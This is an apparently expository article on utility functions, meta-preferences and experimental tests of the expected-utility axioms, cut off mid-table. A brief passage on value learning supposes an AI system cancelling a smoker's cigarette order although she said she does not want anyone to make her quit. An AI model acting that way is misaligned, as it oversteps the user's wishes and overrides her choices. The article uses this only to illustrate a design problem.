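# Meta-preferences, inconsistent human preferences and the utility-function model of human values

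## What are utility functions and meta-preferences?

A utility function assigns a number to each option, with higher numbers for the options a person prefers. Economists use utility functions to model consumers, decision theorists to define rational choice under uncertainty, and some AI researchers to specify what a machine should pursue on someone's behalf. In each case, a single ranking represents everything the person values.

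People's attitudes are more complex than a single ranking suggests. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, or about how to form, weigh or act on them. For example, a woman may enjoy gambling but wish that she did not. A process preference is a preference about how an outcome comes about, and some authors count it as a meta-preference too. A man may get exactly the result he wanted but resent it because somebody forced it on him. Philosophers and economists have argued for half a century over whether a utility function can represent such attitudes.

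### From preferences to numbers

In decision theory, a preference is a comparison between options. The basic relation is weak preference, written A ≼ B, which means that a person considers B at least as good as A. She strictly prefers B to A if A ≼ B holds and B ≼ A does not, and she is indifferent if both hold. An ordinal utility function u gives every option a number so that u(A) ≤ u(B) exactly when A ≼ B.

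Some preferences cannot be represented by a utility function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), an ordinal utility function over a finite set of options exists if and only if the preferences are complete (they rank every pair of options, ties included) and transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C). Any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so numbers cannot represent a person who has no view about a pair. They also cannot represent someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, because tea would need a higher number than itself. If the preferences meet both conditions, one can order the options from worst to best, give tied options the same place, and number the places.

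Those numbers show only the order of preferences, which is not enough for decisions under uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. She most prefers to stay dry without an umbrella, then to stay dry with one, and least prefers to get wet. If these outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the order is the same, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it.

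So the gaps between the numbers have to mean something. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, found a way to measure them with lotteries. Suppose someone likes Cardiff better than Bangkok and Bangkok better than Amsterdam as a holiday. Offer her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the odds until she is indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a three-in-four chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff: with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 0.75. In general the expected utility of a lottery L is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

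EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ)

An expected-utility function represents a person's preferences if she always weakly prefers the lottery with the higher EU.

### The four axioms

The holiday calculation was based on the assumption that the person values a lottery at its expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern (1944) derived this from four conditions, or axioms, on the person's preferences.

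- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person finds one at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if she finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, she finds C at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if she finds B at least as good as A, she still does so after someone mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with the same third option.

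Continuity implies that people would accept a small enough risk of death to gain ten dollars, which looks doubtful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the people who reject such a gamble will cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Independence means ignoring whatever two lotteries have in common when choosing between them. People violate this axiom in a famous experiment by Maurice Allais.

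The theorem is that a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if some expected-utility function represents them. That function is unique apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit, as with temperature scales. (The proof also assumes that a lottery whose prizes are lotteries reduces to a simple one by the ordinary rules of probability.) The holiday example shows how the axioms apply to an even chance of Bangkok or Cardiff. By Continuity, some lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam is as good as Bangkok, and in this example it is the one with a three-in-four chance of Cardiff. By Independence, replacing Bangkok with that lottery doesn't change how much she likes the whole. The result is a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam alone, with a ½ × ¾ + ½ = ⅞ chance of Cardiff, which is also its expected utility. Any lottery over the three cities can be reduced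 in this way to a chance of the best one, and the person prefers the higher chance.

Preferences that satisfy all four axioms are called coherent. The theorem is not evidence that anyone has coherent preferences. A person with coherent preferences doesn't have to calculate anything or be selfish. She may prefer her own death to her child's, in which case her utility function assigns her own death the higher number. Utility functions also give no way to compare how much two people value an outcome. Two travellers' functions may assign Cardiff the same number even if one has always longed to go there and the other merely dislikes it less than the alternatives.

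How demanding the axioms are depends on what a preference is. If a preference is what a person chooses, as in the "revealed preference" tradition in economics, then Completeness holds automatically, because she has to choose something. Most philosophers instead think of a preference as a judgment that explains the choice. Completeness is then a real constraint, because a person may well have no view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty. The first definition seems to make Completeness too easy to satisfy, since it would count a desperate coin toss between two careers as a preference for the one that came up. The theorem does not settle whether rationality requires coherent preferences, which is also disputed.

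### Preferences about preferences

Consider a smoker who wants to quit and wishes that she did not crave cigarettes. She does not want anyone to make her quit.

Her wish about the craving is the kind of attitude that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt made central to his account of what a person is. In 1971 he described an addict who hates his addiction. This man wants the drug and also wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to be the one that moves him. When he takes the drug anyway, he experiences the craving as a force foreign to him. Frankfurt contrasted him with a "wanton", an addict who has no preference about which of his desires he acts on. Both men take the drug, so a utility function fitted only to their drug-taking would be the same for both and would leave out the difference between them.

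The decision theorist Richard Jeffrey gave the idea a logical form in "Preference among Preferences" (*The Journal of Philosophy*, 1974). In his decision theory, people rank propositions. "I prefer smoking to abstaining" is itself a proposition, so a smoker can rank it too, and she can rank it below "I prefer abstaining to smoking". One later objection is that a minimally rational agent has to prefer the preferences she actually has, so Jeffrey's model cannot describe an unwilling addict. The objection has some force, because if she really ranks smoking above abstaining, a preference that leads her to smoke gets her what she ranks higher. But it also leaves her with a craving, which she may mind for its own sake.

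Ji (2025), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, takes "preferring a preference" to mean preferring to behave as if one held the preference, and distinguishes this from wanting to have certain desires. In Ji's example, a wife, Amy, finds the dishes undone. She may be upset that they are dirty, or that her husband deliberately left them. In another case, he washes them willingly, and she is upset because she knows that he dislikes it. Similarly, the smoker may want to be someone who turns cigarettes down, or someone who isn't tempted by them. A drug that removed her craving would free her from temptation, but it might undermine her wish to turn cigarettes down if she valued the act of refusing.

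Amartya Sen objected more broadly in *Rational Fools* (1977) that economists give each person one preference ordering and expect it to represent his interests, measure his welfare, express his view of what ought to happen and predict what he does. He asked, "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" (reprinted in *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006). Sen distinguished sympathy, where a person suffers because someone else does, from commitment, where a person does what she believes will leave her worse off than an available alternative. That suggests at least three rankings for each person: one for narrow self-interest, one for self-interest that includes sympathy, and one for her commitments. According to the abstract of *Rational Fools*, a richer structure has to replace the single ranking, one with "metarankings", or rankings of rankings, such as a person's view that it would be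 better to act on her commitments than on her interests.

In defense of the single ranking, the draft chapter *Rational Choice Theory, Commitment, and Toward a Rational Basis for Quitting Smoking* traces Sen's argument to his reading of a preference as a belief about what will make one better off. If a preference is instead a ranking of options with all things considered, it already takes commitments into account. This reply works for commitment but less well for the smoker, because an all-things-considered ranking records only her overall judgment and omits the fact that she disowns one of the considerations behind it.

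Papers disagree about how much a meta-preference should count. *Second-Order Preferences and Instrumental Rationality* (2011) rejects the view that second-order preferences trump first-order ones, and says they matter only in judging actions that change or maintain a first-order preference. On this view, the smoker's wish is a reason to see a therapist, but it is a reason to refuse tonight's cigarette only if refusing helps weaken the craving. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) takes a middle position. It holds that any account of a person's interests should include meta-preferences, but that a weak one should not automatically override a strong first-order preference.

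People can also have preferences about their meta-preferences. Many people would endorse the rule that a choice between two desserts should not depend on a third that they do not take. *Learning (meta-)preferences*, an essay on AI control, gives the counterexample of a diner who takes the second-largest piece of cake so as not to look greedy. If the largest piece were removed, she would take a smaller one, so her choice depends on the other options available. She breaks the rule and, on reflection, approves of breaking it, which is a preference about a meta-preference.

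The smoker's objection to being made to quit is a process preference. She would much rather stop smoking because she decided to than because her family locked the cigarettes away, even if her health were the same in both cases. A utility function can represent this difference only if the description of an outcome includes how it came about. Her wish about her craving, by contrast, concerns what she wants, regardless of how she comes to want it. Both kinds of attitude can apply when the result is itself a preference. Franklin and colleagues use the term "preference-change preferences" for preferences about how a preference forms. For example, someone may be glad to acquire a taste by learning but object to acquiring the same taste through subliminal messages.

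### Three claims about people and utility functions

The claim that humans "have" a utility function can mean different things. The descriptive claim is that people's actual choices fit one. The ideal-reflection claim is that their values would fit one if they had enough time, information and calm to think them through. The approximation claim is that a utility function is a useful model of a person even though it fits nobody exactly.

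Experiments most directly test the descriptive claim about how people actually decide. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility, the theory makes faulty predictions in many real-life situations, but this does not settle how people should decide.

The ideal-reflection claim has a version in economics, where some authors want policy to serve people's "purified" preferences. *The Econ within or the Econ above* identifies these with the preferences an agent would have if she were structurally rational, which means roughly that her attitudes fit together. No experiment on actual choices can refute a claim of this form, which makes it safer than the descriptive claim but also harder to support. Franklin and colleagues raise a deeper difficulty, which is that somebody has to pick the conditions for ideal reflection, such as full information, calm and time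 to ponder, and that choice expresses a meta-preference. A person may feel that her true preferences come out in the heat of the moment, in which case what counts as ideal reflection for her depends on the attitudes that reflection was supposed to sort out.

Whether the approximation is good enough depends on its purpose. According to the draft chapter on quitting smoking, an economist who studies a whole economy may reasonably assume perfect rationality, because individual departures from it might cancel out, but the assumption isn't warranted for addiction. A system that acts on behalf of one person can't rely on other people's errors to cancel out that person's.

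The question became practical with value learning, in which an AI system infers what people value from their behaviour, statements or judgments, because the designer has to decide what the system should look for. *Learning (meta-)preferences* discusses a well-known proposal called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which models the human as someone who knows her true reward function (a numerical score for how well things go) and tries to maximise it. The essay objects that nothing in this design favours behaviour over statements, or the reverse, when the two conflict. The smoker buys cigarettes every week and tells everyone that she wants to stop. If the system goes by her purchases, it will order more cigarettes. If it goes by her stated wish to stop, it may cancel the order, although she has said that she does not want anyone to make her quit.

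## Do people's choices fit a single utility function?

Experimenters test the descriptive claim by checking whether people's choices satisfy the axioms, especially Independence and Transitivity. The main difficulty is that people often answer the same question differently on different days, which makes it hard to tell a real violation of an axiom from a careless answer.

### The Allais paradox

The French economist Maurice Allais described two choices in 1953. With his francs changed to dollars, they are:

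- A, $1 million for certain, or B, an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
- C, an 11% chance of $1 million and otherwise nothing, or D, a 10% chance of $5 million and otherwise nothing.

Many people choose A and D. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. If an expected-utility function represents these choices, then:

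A over B: u(1) > 0.89u(1) + 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0), so 0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0)

D over C: 0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0), so 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1)

The two conclusions contradict each other, so no such function exists. The choices violate Independence, which requires people to ignore what two lotteries have in common when choosing between them. A and B share an 89% chance of $1 million, and C and D share an 89% chance of nothing. Apart from these shared parts, A is the same as C and B is the same as D, so someone who follows Independence has to choose either A and C or B and D.

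The choices are consistent with Transitivity, since the lotteries can be ranked in the order A, B, D, C. Numbers can be assigned to match that ranking, but they won't be expected utilities. The derivation also assumes that "nothing" is the same outcome in every lottery. A person who would reproach herself for turning down a certain million may think it worse to get nothing from B than to get nothing from D. If these two outcomes have separate utilities, the contradiction disappears.

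Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used smaller amounts in *Prospect Theory* (1979). Of their 72 respondents, 82% chose a guaranteed 2,400 Israeli pounds over a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. When Kahneman and Tversky removed a 66% chance of 2,400 from both options, 83% chose the gamble. In 2020 Kai Ruggeri and colleagues repeated the 1979 questions with 4,098 people in 19 countries and replicated the results for 94% of items, though the effects were somewhat weaker.

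The prizes in both studies were hypothetical. Pavlo Blavatskyy, Andreas Ortmann and Valentyn Panchenko reviewed the experiments in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (2022) and concluded that the Allais pattern depends heavily on how the experiment is designed. It tends to appear when the prizes are large and hypothetical and the middle prize is close to the top one. It tends to reverse when the risky lotteries split their probability equally between the best and worst prizes. So experimenters can reliably produce the pattern, but it doesn't describe how people choose under risk in general.

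Careless answers are a poor explanation for the large majorities Kahneman and Tversky found in 1979. A's expected utility exceeds B's by 0.11u(1) − 0.10u(5) − 0.01u(0), and C's exceeds D's by the same amount. If people make more mistakes when two options are closer in value, they should make equally many in both pairs, so about the same share should choose the safer option in each. In Kahneman and Tversky's version, 82% chose it in the first pair and 17% in the second.

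Noise is a better explanation of the related "common-ratio effect". In the 1979 study, 80% of respondents preferred a certain 3,000 pounds to an 80% chance of 4,000, but 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second pair is the first with every chance of winning divided by four. This also divides the difference in expected utility between the options by four, so people should make more mistakes in the second pair. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) asked 900 people for valuations instead of choices and found no systematic preference of this kind. They then gave the same people choices and showed how noise could produce the effect.

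### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported another inconsistency in 1971. They paired bets with similar expected winnings. Each pair had a "P-bet", with a high chance of a modest prize, and a "$-bet", with a lower chance of a large one. In a pair from a later experiment, the P-bet had a 35-in-36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise lost $1, and the $-bet had an 11-in-36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise lost $1.50. Participants chose between the two bets and, in a separate task, put a price on each.

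Of the 173 participants in Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 127 (73%) gave the $-bet the higher price in every pair in which they had chosen the P-bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the experiments were at fault and ran their own with real payments in 1979. Their participants priced the $-bet higher about 70% of the time when they chose the P-bet, but priced the P-bet higher only about 13% of the time when they chose the $-bet. Random mistakes alone would be unlikely to run so heavily in one direction.

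A preference reversal looks like a violation of Transitivity. Suppose a woman chooses the P-bet over the $-bet but prices the P-bet at $4 and the $-bet at $6. If each price is exactly as good to her as the bet, her preferences form a cycle, because she prefers the P-bet to the $-bet, finds the $-bet as good as $6, prefers $6 to $4, and finds $4 as good as the P-bet. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman tested this interpretation in *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (1990) by also asking people to choose between each bet and a sum between the two prices, such as $5. If the woman prefers $5 to both bets, her choices are transitive and she priced the $-bet too high. About two thirds of the reversals were of this kind, and only about a tenth were cycles.

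Slovic concluded that people often construct a preference when asked for one. To price a bet, a person may start from the prize, such as the $-bet's $16 prize, and adjust too little for the odds. To choose between bets, she may look mainly at the chance of winning. A utility function fitted to her choices would rank the P-bet higher, and one fitted to her prices would rank the $-bet higher. Some preferences are already settled, since nobody has to work out whether she prefers $16 to $4. But a person is especially likely to have no settled view when two bets have nearly equal expected winnings.

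### Tversky's cycles

If people's choices go round in a circle, even an ordinal utility function can't represent them. Tversky looked for such cycles in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) with five lotteries. These are the versions that Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), adjusted to 2007 prices:

| Lottery | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
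| Chance of winning | 7/24 | 8/24 | 9/24 | 10/24 | 11/24 |
| Prize | $28.00 | $26.60 | $25.20 | $23.80 | $22.40 |

Tversky thought people might compare the lotteries one feature at a time. A person might take the larger prize when the odds are close, but the better odds when they differ a lot. Psychologists call this rule a lexicographic semiorder. Someone who ignores differences in the odds of up to 2/24 chooses a over b and b over d for the larger prizes, but d over a for the better odds.

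Tversky gave 18 students a pretest and kept the eight whose answers suggested such a rule. Each of them chose between every pair of lotteries 20 times over five weekly sessions, with other choices mixed in, and played one chosen lottery for real at the end of each session. He counted a student as preferring x to y if she chose x more than half the time. He then tested whether students who preferred x to y and y to z also chose x over z at least half the time, a condition called weak stochastic transitivity. Five of the eight violated it to a statistically significant degree.

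In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne found an error in Tversky's test, and with their correction only one of the eight students had a significant violation. Regenwetter and colleagues counted fewer than 25 citations of the correction over 20 years, compared with more than 600 of Tversky. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reports that more accurate methods have since raised that number of students to three.

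### Cycles or changes of mind?

Regenwetter and colleagues objected to the criterion because a person who always has transitive preferences can violate it. They imagined a doctoral student who regularly offers his adviser a choice of two places to meet. Two thirds of the time she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre. She always picks the place nearer to where she is teaching, and she teaches in three different buildings during the week. Her ranking is transitive every day, and the cycle appears only when the student adds up her choices.

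In the "mixture model" that Regenwetter and colleagues proposed, a person has some transitive ranking each time she chooses, but the ranking can vary. To test the model they used a condition called the triangle inequality. Let P(xy) be the probability that she chooses x over y. Then for any three options:

P(xy) + P(yz) − P(xz) ≤ 1

She must rank x above y and y above z at the same time with a probability of at least P(xy) + P(yz) − 1, and whenever she does, she also ranks x above z. P(xy) + P(yz) − P(xz) therefore can't exceed 1. The adviser satisfies this condition, since ⅔ + ⅔ − ⅓ = 1. Suppose a second adviser chooses the alumni centre over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the alumni centre over the coffee shop 70% of the time. He passes Tversky's test, but no mixture of transitive rankings could produce his choices, because 0.9 + 0.9 −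 0.7 = 1.1.

Six of Tversky's eight students violated the triangle inequality, but only one violation was statistically significant, and another was borderline. Regenwetter and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 students they had not screened. Four violated the inequality, one of them significantly. Eight violated it with a second set of lotteries that all had the same expected value, but only the same student's violation was significant. No violation was significant when the prizes were items such as books and film rentals. Regenwetter and colleagues concluded that there was little evidence that people have intransitive preferences.

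They also checked whether their test could detect violations of the mixture model. They randomly drew 1,000 sets of choice probabilities that violated the model and simulated an experiment on each. The test rejected the model in 76.6% of cases, which is good average power, but people's actual violations may be smaller than the simulated ones.

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agreed that the evidence against transitivity was "underwhelming" but disputed the test. He imagined someone who makes all three choices among A, B and C in each of 100 rounds. In 66 rounds she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, and in the other 34 she reverses all three choices. Every round is a cycle, yet her choices satisfy the triangle inequality, because 0.66 + 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.98. Her proportions are almost the same as those of someone like the adviser, who never makes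 a cycle in any round. Telling the two apart requires knowing which choices were made in the same round, and Tversky's surviving data contain only the proportions.

Birnbaum preferred a "true and error" model, in which a person has fixed preferences during a round of choices but makes random mistakes. Experimenters can estimate how often she makes them by asking the same question twice in a round. If she makes a mistake with probability e, her two answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e), so someone whose answers differ 32% of the time has an error rate of 20%. Experimenters can then check whether mistakes alone could explain the cycles.

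The triangle inequality can also fail when preferences are transitive. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) gave the example of a person who always prefers x to y and y to z but makes mistakes 5% of the time in those two choices and 25% of the time between x and z. Then 0.95 + 0.95 − 0.75 = 1.15, which is above the inequality's limit of 1. So a violation shows that the choices don't come from transitive rankings alone, but they could still come from transitive preferences with mistakes.

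### Models that predict cycles

The mixture model may pass a test because it permits a wide range of behaviour. In 2020 and 2024, Ranyard and colleagues therefore compared transitive models with one that can predict cycles. They assumed that people weigh the difference in prizes against the difference in odds, and that the balance depends on how many steps apart two lotteries are in Tversky's list.

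For Tversky's first student, the estimated log-odds of choosing the larger prize are 2.52 − 0.98d, where d is the number of steps between the two lotteries. The student therefore takes the larger prize about 82% of the time when the lotteries are neighbours, 64% when they are two steps apart, 40% at three steps and 20% at four. This means the student usually chooses a over c and c over d, but d over a.

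The tests give different results for this student. The triangle inequality test gives a p-value of 0.34, so it doesn't rule out the mixture model. The test of weak stochastic transitivity gives 0.01, which counts as a significant violation. Ranyard and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which measure how well one model predicts the data compared with another. The student's choices were about a tenth as probable under the triangle inequality as under a model with no restrictions.

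Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2020) found in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences* that a model predicting cycles fitted best for about a third of the participants in Tversky's study and six replications. For about a third of those participants, a transitive model also fitted well, so the result was inconclusive. The researchers' 2024 analysis covered 116 participants in five of the studies. Models that violate weak stochastic transitivity fitted best for 29% of them on conventional tests and had strong support for 35% on Bayesian tests. For models that violate the stricter triangle inequality, the corresponding shares were 16% and 23%.

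These percentages depend on how one counts 26 people whom the experimenters screened out after a pretest. Ranyard and colleagues included them in the total, which in effect counts them as having no cycles. Without them, the shares for weak stochastic transitivity rise to 38% and 46%, but the remaining group was partly selected for cycles.

Experimenters can predict who will make cycles, which is better evidence that the cycles aren't just mistakes. In four of the studies, they had a separate set of choices from the same people. In the main experiment, a model predicting cycles fitted best for 19 of the 29 participants whose separate choices pointed to cycles, and for 4 of the 31 whose separate choices did not. Random mistakes would not produce such a difference, although people whose rankings vary in the same way each time might.

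### What response times add

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues used the speed of people's choices to separate preferences from noise. They assumed that people make more mistakes, and take longer, when they value two options more equally, so mistakes should tend to be slow. If a person usually chooses x over y but is much faster when she chooses y, we can be less sure that she prefers x than we would be from the choice frequencies alone.

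Their exact condition for a preference for x is that, whatever deadline one sets, she has chosen x at least as often as y among the choices she made by then:

p(x,y) F(x,y)(t) ≥ p(y,x) F(y,x)(t) for every time t

Here p(x,y) is the share of times she chose x, and F(x,y)(t) is the share of those choices that took no longer than t. If the condition holds, and holds strictly at some time, she can't prefer y under any noise that averages to zero. The method also allows for changes of mind. If a person's utilities fluctuate, each option's average utility is still a number, so ranking the options by those averages can't produce a cycle.

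In an experiment by Tobias Kalenscher and colleagues, one participant chose a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425 in 65% of trials, the 38% chance of $425 over a 35% chance of $450 in 90%, and the 35% chance of $450 over the 41% chance of $400 in 60%. All three preferences passed the response-time test, so Alós-Ferrer and colleagues counted this as a real cycle. Another participant showed a similar cycle, in 55%, 80% and 60% of trials, but one of the three preferences failed the test, so that case was undecided.

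They applied the method to Kalenscher's 30 participants and to 60 from an experiment by Clintin Davis-Stober and colleagues. In the Davis-Stober data, the method could establish every preference along about 21% of the possible loops through the lotteries, and on average 19.2% of those loops were cycles. In the Kalenscher data it could do so for 54% of the loops, of which 13.8% were cycles. The share of loops that were cycles varied widely between individuals, from 0% to 50% in the Kalenscher data.

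The method confirmed an average of 19% of the apparent cycles (violations of weak stochastic transitivity) in the Davis-Stober data and 40% in the Kalenscher data. The rest may be noise or real cycles that the method could not confirm.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call their evidence conclusive, which seems too strong. Their theorem is about a person's true choice frequencies and response times, but an experimenter has only a sample. In the Kalenscher experiment each pair came up 20 times, so the 60% in the example is about 12 choices. The method also assumes that quick choices reflect strong preferences. Still, it rules out explanations that earlier tests could not, because it does not assume that mistakes are equally likely in both directions.

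### Which axioms fail, and how often?

Large majorities of people violate the independence axiom in some choices, particularly between a certain prize and a slightly risky one. In other choices, violations are rare or go in the opposite direction. Noise in people's choices can explain much of the common-ratio effect, but not the majorities who violate independence in the classic Allais experiments.

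Transitivity fails less often. Estimates range from about one participant in 18 to about one in three, depending on the test. These figures come from lotteries that Tversky designed to produce cycles, so they probably overstate how often people make cyclic choices in ordinary life. Most participants fitted a transitive model, but Ranyard and colleagues found in 2020 that many of them simply took the better odds, or the larger prize, nearly every time. A utility function fits those choices, but it may predict badly once the differences they had ignored become large enough to matter to them.

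The experiments provide no evidence that people's preferences are complete, because participants had to pick one lottery from every pair and could not say that they were indifferent or had no view. Regenwetter and colleagues pointed out that forced choices may also create false cycles, because a person with no view may choose almost at random, and majorities close to 50% can easily form a cycle by chance.

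Even if changes of mind explain most of the apparent cycles, it doesn't follow that each person has a single utility function. The adviser in the example has a different ranking in each building, though one function can still represent all her choices if it accounts for her distance from each meeting place. But nobody has identified what changed from one choice to the next for the people who chose between Tversky's lotteries.

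## Do people regard their own inconsistencies as mistakes?

Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, violated the independence axiom when he first considered Allais's problem. After thinking it over, he reversed one of his choices, and in 1954 he wrote that he had "corrected an error".

Savage's wish that his preferences obey the axiom is a meta-preference. If most people share it, a utility function might describe the choices they want to make, even though it doesn't fit the ones they do make. An adviser, or a machine acting for them, could then claim to serve them by correcting their choices. But if people understand the axiom and reject it, the same correction would override what they want. To find out whether people accept the axiom, experimenters have shown them their violations and let them reconsider.

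### Arguments for and against an axiom

In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Slovic and Tversky tested whether other people react as Savage did. They gave participants Allais's problem and a similar one by Daniel Ellsberg, in which some probabilities are unknown. Participants chose, then read arguments for and against their choices. Few changed their minds, as Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) note in *When Choices Are Mistakes*. In a second experiment, participants read the arguments before choosing. They found the argument against the independence axiom more convincing in both problems, yet most of them obeyed the axiom in Allais's problem. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) call these results puzzling in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*.

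Humphrey and Kruse repeated the study in 2023 with more participants and real payments. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants systematically violated the axiom after reading the arguments, but not before.

Other experiments gave mixed results. In 1968 MacCrimmon discussed several axioms with business executives for about half an hour, and most of their choices obeyed the axioms either at the start or after the discussion. Later researchers worried that he had steered the executives. In 2017 Eli trained participants to understand three rules: the independence axiom, a rule based on Allais's reasoning, and a rule that conflicts with both. Benjamin and colleagues report that among participants who understood all three, the largest group made Allais's choices, so misunderstanding the independence axiom can't explain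 why this group violated it.

### Letting a rule decide

Nielsen and Rehbeck asked 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, whether they wanted rules to choose for them, without arguing for the rules. Each rule expressed one of six axioms, with coloured circles standing for lotteries that the participants had not yet seen. If a participant picked transitivity and then chose A over B and B over C, the computer would choose A over C for her. Otherwise, she would make that choice herself. Her decision about the rule could determine her payment, so she had a reason to pick only the rules she wanted to follow in every case.

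People might pick a rule to please the experimenter or to save effort. Nielsen and Rehbeck therefore added a "control axiom" for each axiom, with the opposite conclusion. The control for transitivity would give C rather than A to someone who prefers A to B and B to C. Participants picked the real axioms about 85% of the time and the controls about 11%.

They then answered 33 lottery questions that earlier research suggested would provoke violations. In one question, the first lottery offered a 10% chance of $2, a 5% chance of $16 and an 85% chance of $19, while the second offered a 5% chance of $2, a 5% chance of $3 and a 90% chance of $19. The first looks better if you compare the middle prizes, but the second gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given sum, so choosing the first violates the axiom of stochastic dominance. About half the participants chose the first. Picking an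 axiom did not make people more likely to obey it. Those who had picked an axiom violated it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Finally, the computer showed participants each case where their lottery choices violated an axiom they had picked. They could change their choices, drop the axiom, do both, or do neither. Their revised decisions could also determine their payment. The table shows what they did. The percentages don't always add up to 100, because of rounding and because a few people changed their lottery choices in other ways.

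| Axiom | What it requires | Violations | Changed lotteries to fit | Dropped axiom | Kept both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | Whoever picks A from A, B and C also picks A from A and B | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | Whoever picks A over B and B over C also picks A over C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Consistency | The same answer whenever the same question comes up | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
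| Branch independence | Replacing a part that two lotteries share does not change the choice | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third one does not change the choice | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Stochastic dominance | Picking the lottery with the better chances, as above | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six | | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Controls | The opposite of each axiom | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

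Nielsen and Rehbeck treat a choice as a mistake if the person revises it after seeing that it conflicts with another of her choices. By this definition, most mistakes were in lottery choices and only about a fifth were in the choice of axiom. But for the independence axiom, people most often kept both the axiom and the lottery choices that violated it.

One of the independence questions closely resembled tests of the common-ratio effect. Participants chose between $10 for certain and an 80% chance of $13.50, and then between a 25% chance of $10 and a 20% chance of $13.50. In their online appendix, Nielsen and Rehbeck count 37 people who had picked the independence axiom and violated it on this question. Eleven changed their lottery choices to fit the axiom, four dropped the axiom, and 21 kept both the axiom and their choices.

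### When people violate an axiom on purpose

Herweg and colleagues ran a similar experiment at the University of Bonn and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Their abstract says that roughly 70% of violations are intentional in the cases that allow a clear interpretation. This figure counts neither people nor single lottery choices. Each of 237 students had two chances to violate each of four axioms, and Herweg and colleagues treated each student's behaviour on each axiom as one case. The 948 cases fell into four groups:

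- In 561, the student never violated the axiom.
- In 167, she violated it, and at the end she rejected it and still violated it. These count as intentional.
- In 73, she violated it, but at the end she endorsed it and obeyed it. These count as mistakes.
- In 147, her behaviour was hard to interpret, for example because she endorsed the axiom and still violated it.

The 70% figure is based on the 240 clear cases, 167 of which were intentional. Among all cases with a violation, including the unclear ones, about 43% were intentional and 19% were mistakes.

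In about 71% of the intentional cases, the student had not endorsed the axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck would have left these cases out, because they only offered revisions to people who had picked the axiom. Their result therefore applies only to people who say they want to follow an axiom, whereas the German result covers everyone who violates it.

However, the difference in counting doesn't fully explain why the results differ. Herweg and colleagues tested another 112 students with the lotteries laid out as in the American experiment, and analysed the answers as Nielsen and Rehbeck did. These students dropped the axiom in 36% of 95 violations and changed their lottery choices to fit it in 11%. On the same four axioms, the American participants had dropped the axiom in 14% of violations and changed their lottery choices in 44%.

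Several differences between the experiments could have caused this. The American experiment included control axioms, which may have made the real ones look sensible by comparison, but the German students saw none. The German students also read about "choice assistants" instead of "rules", and nobody told them that their choices were inconsistent. They saw all their choices under an axiom together before deciding whether to keep that axiom.

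The lotteries were different too. Nielsen and Rehbeck's dominance questions hid the better option, so people could easily choose the worse one by accident. Herweg and colleagues used lotteries that gave people a reason to violate the axioms, namely regret. In one question, a single random number decided what both lotteries would pay:

| Probability | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
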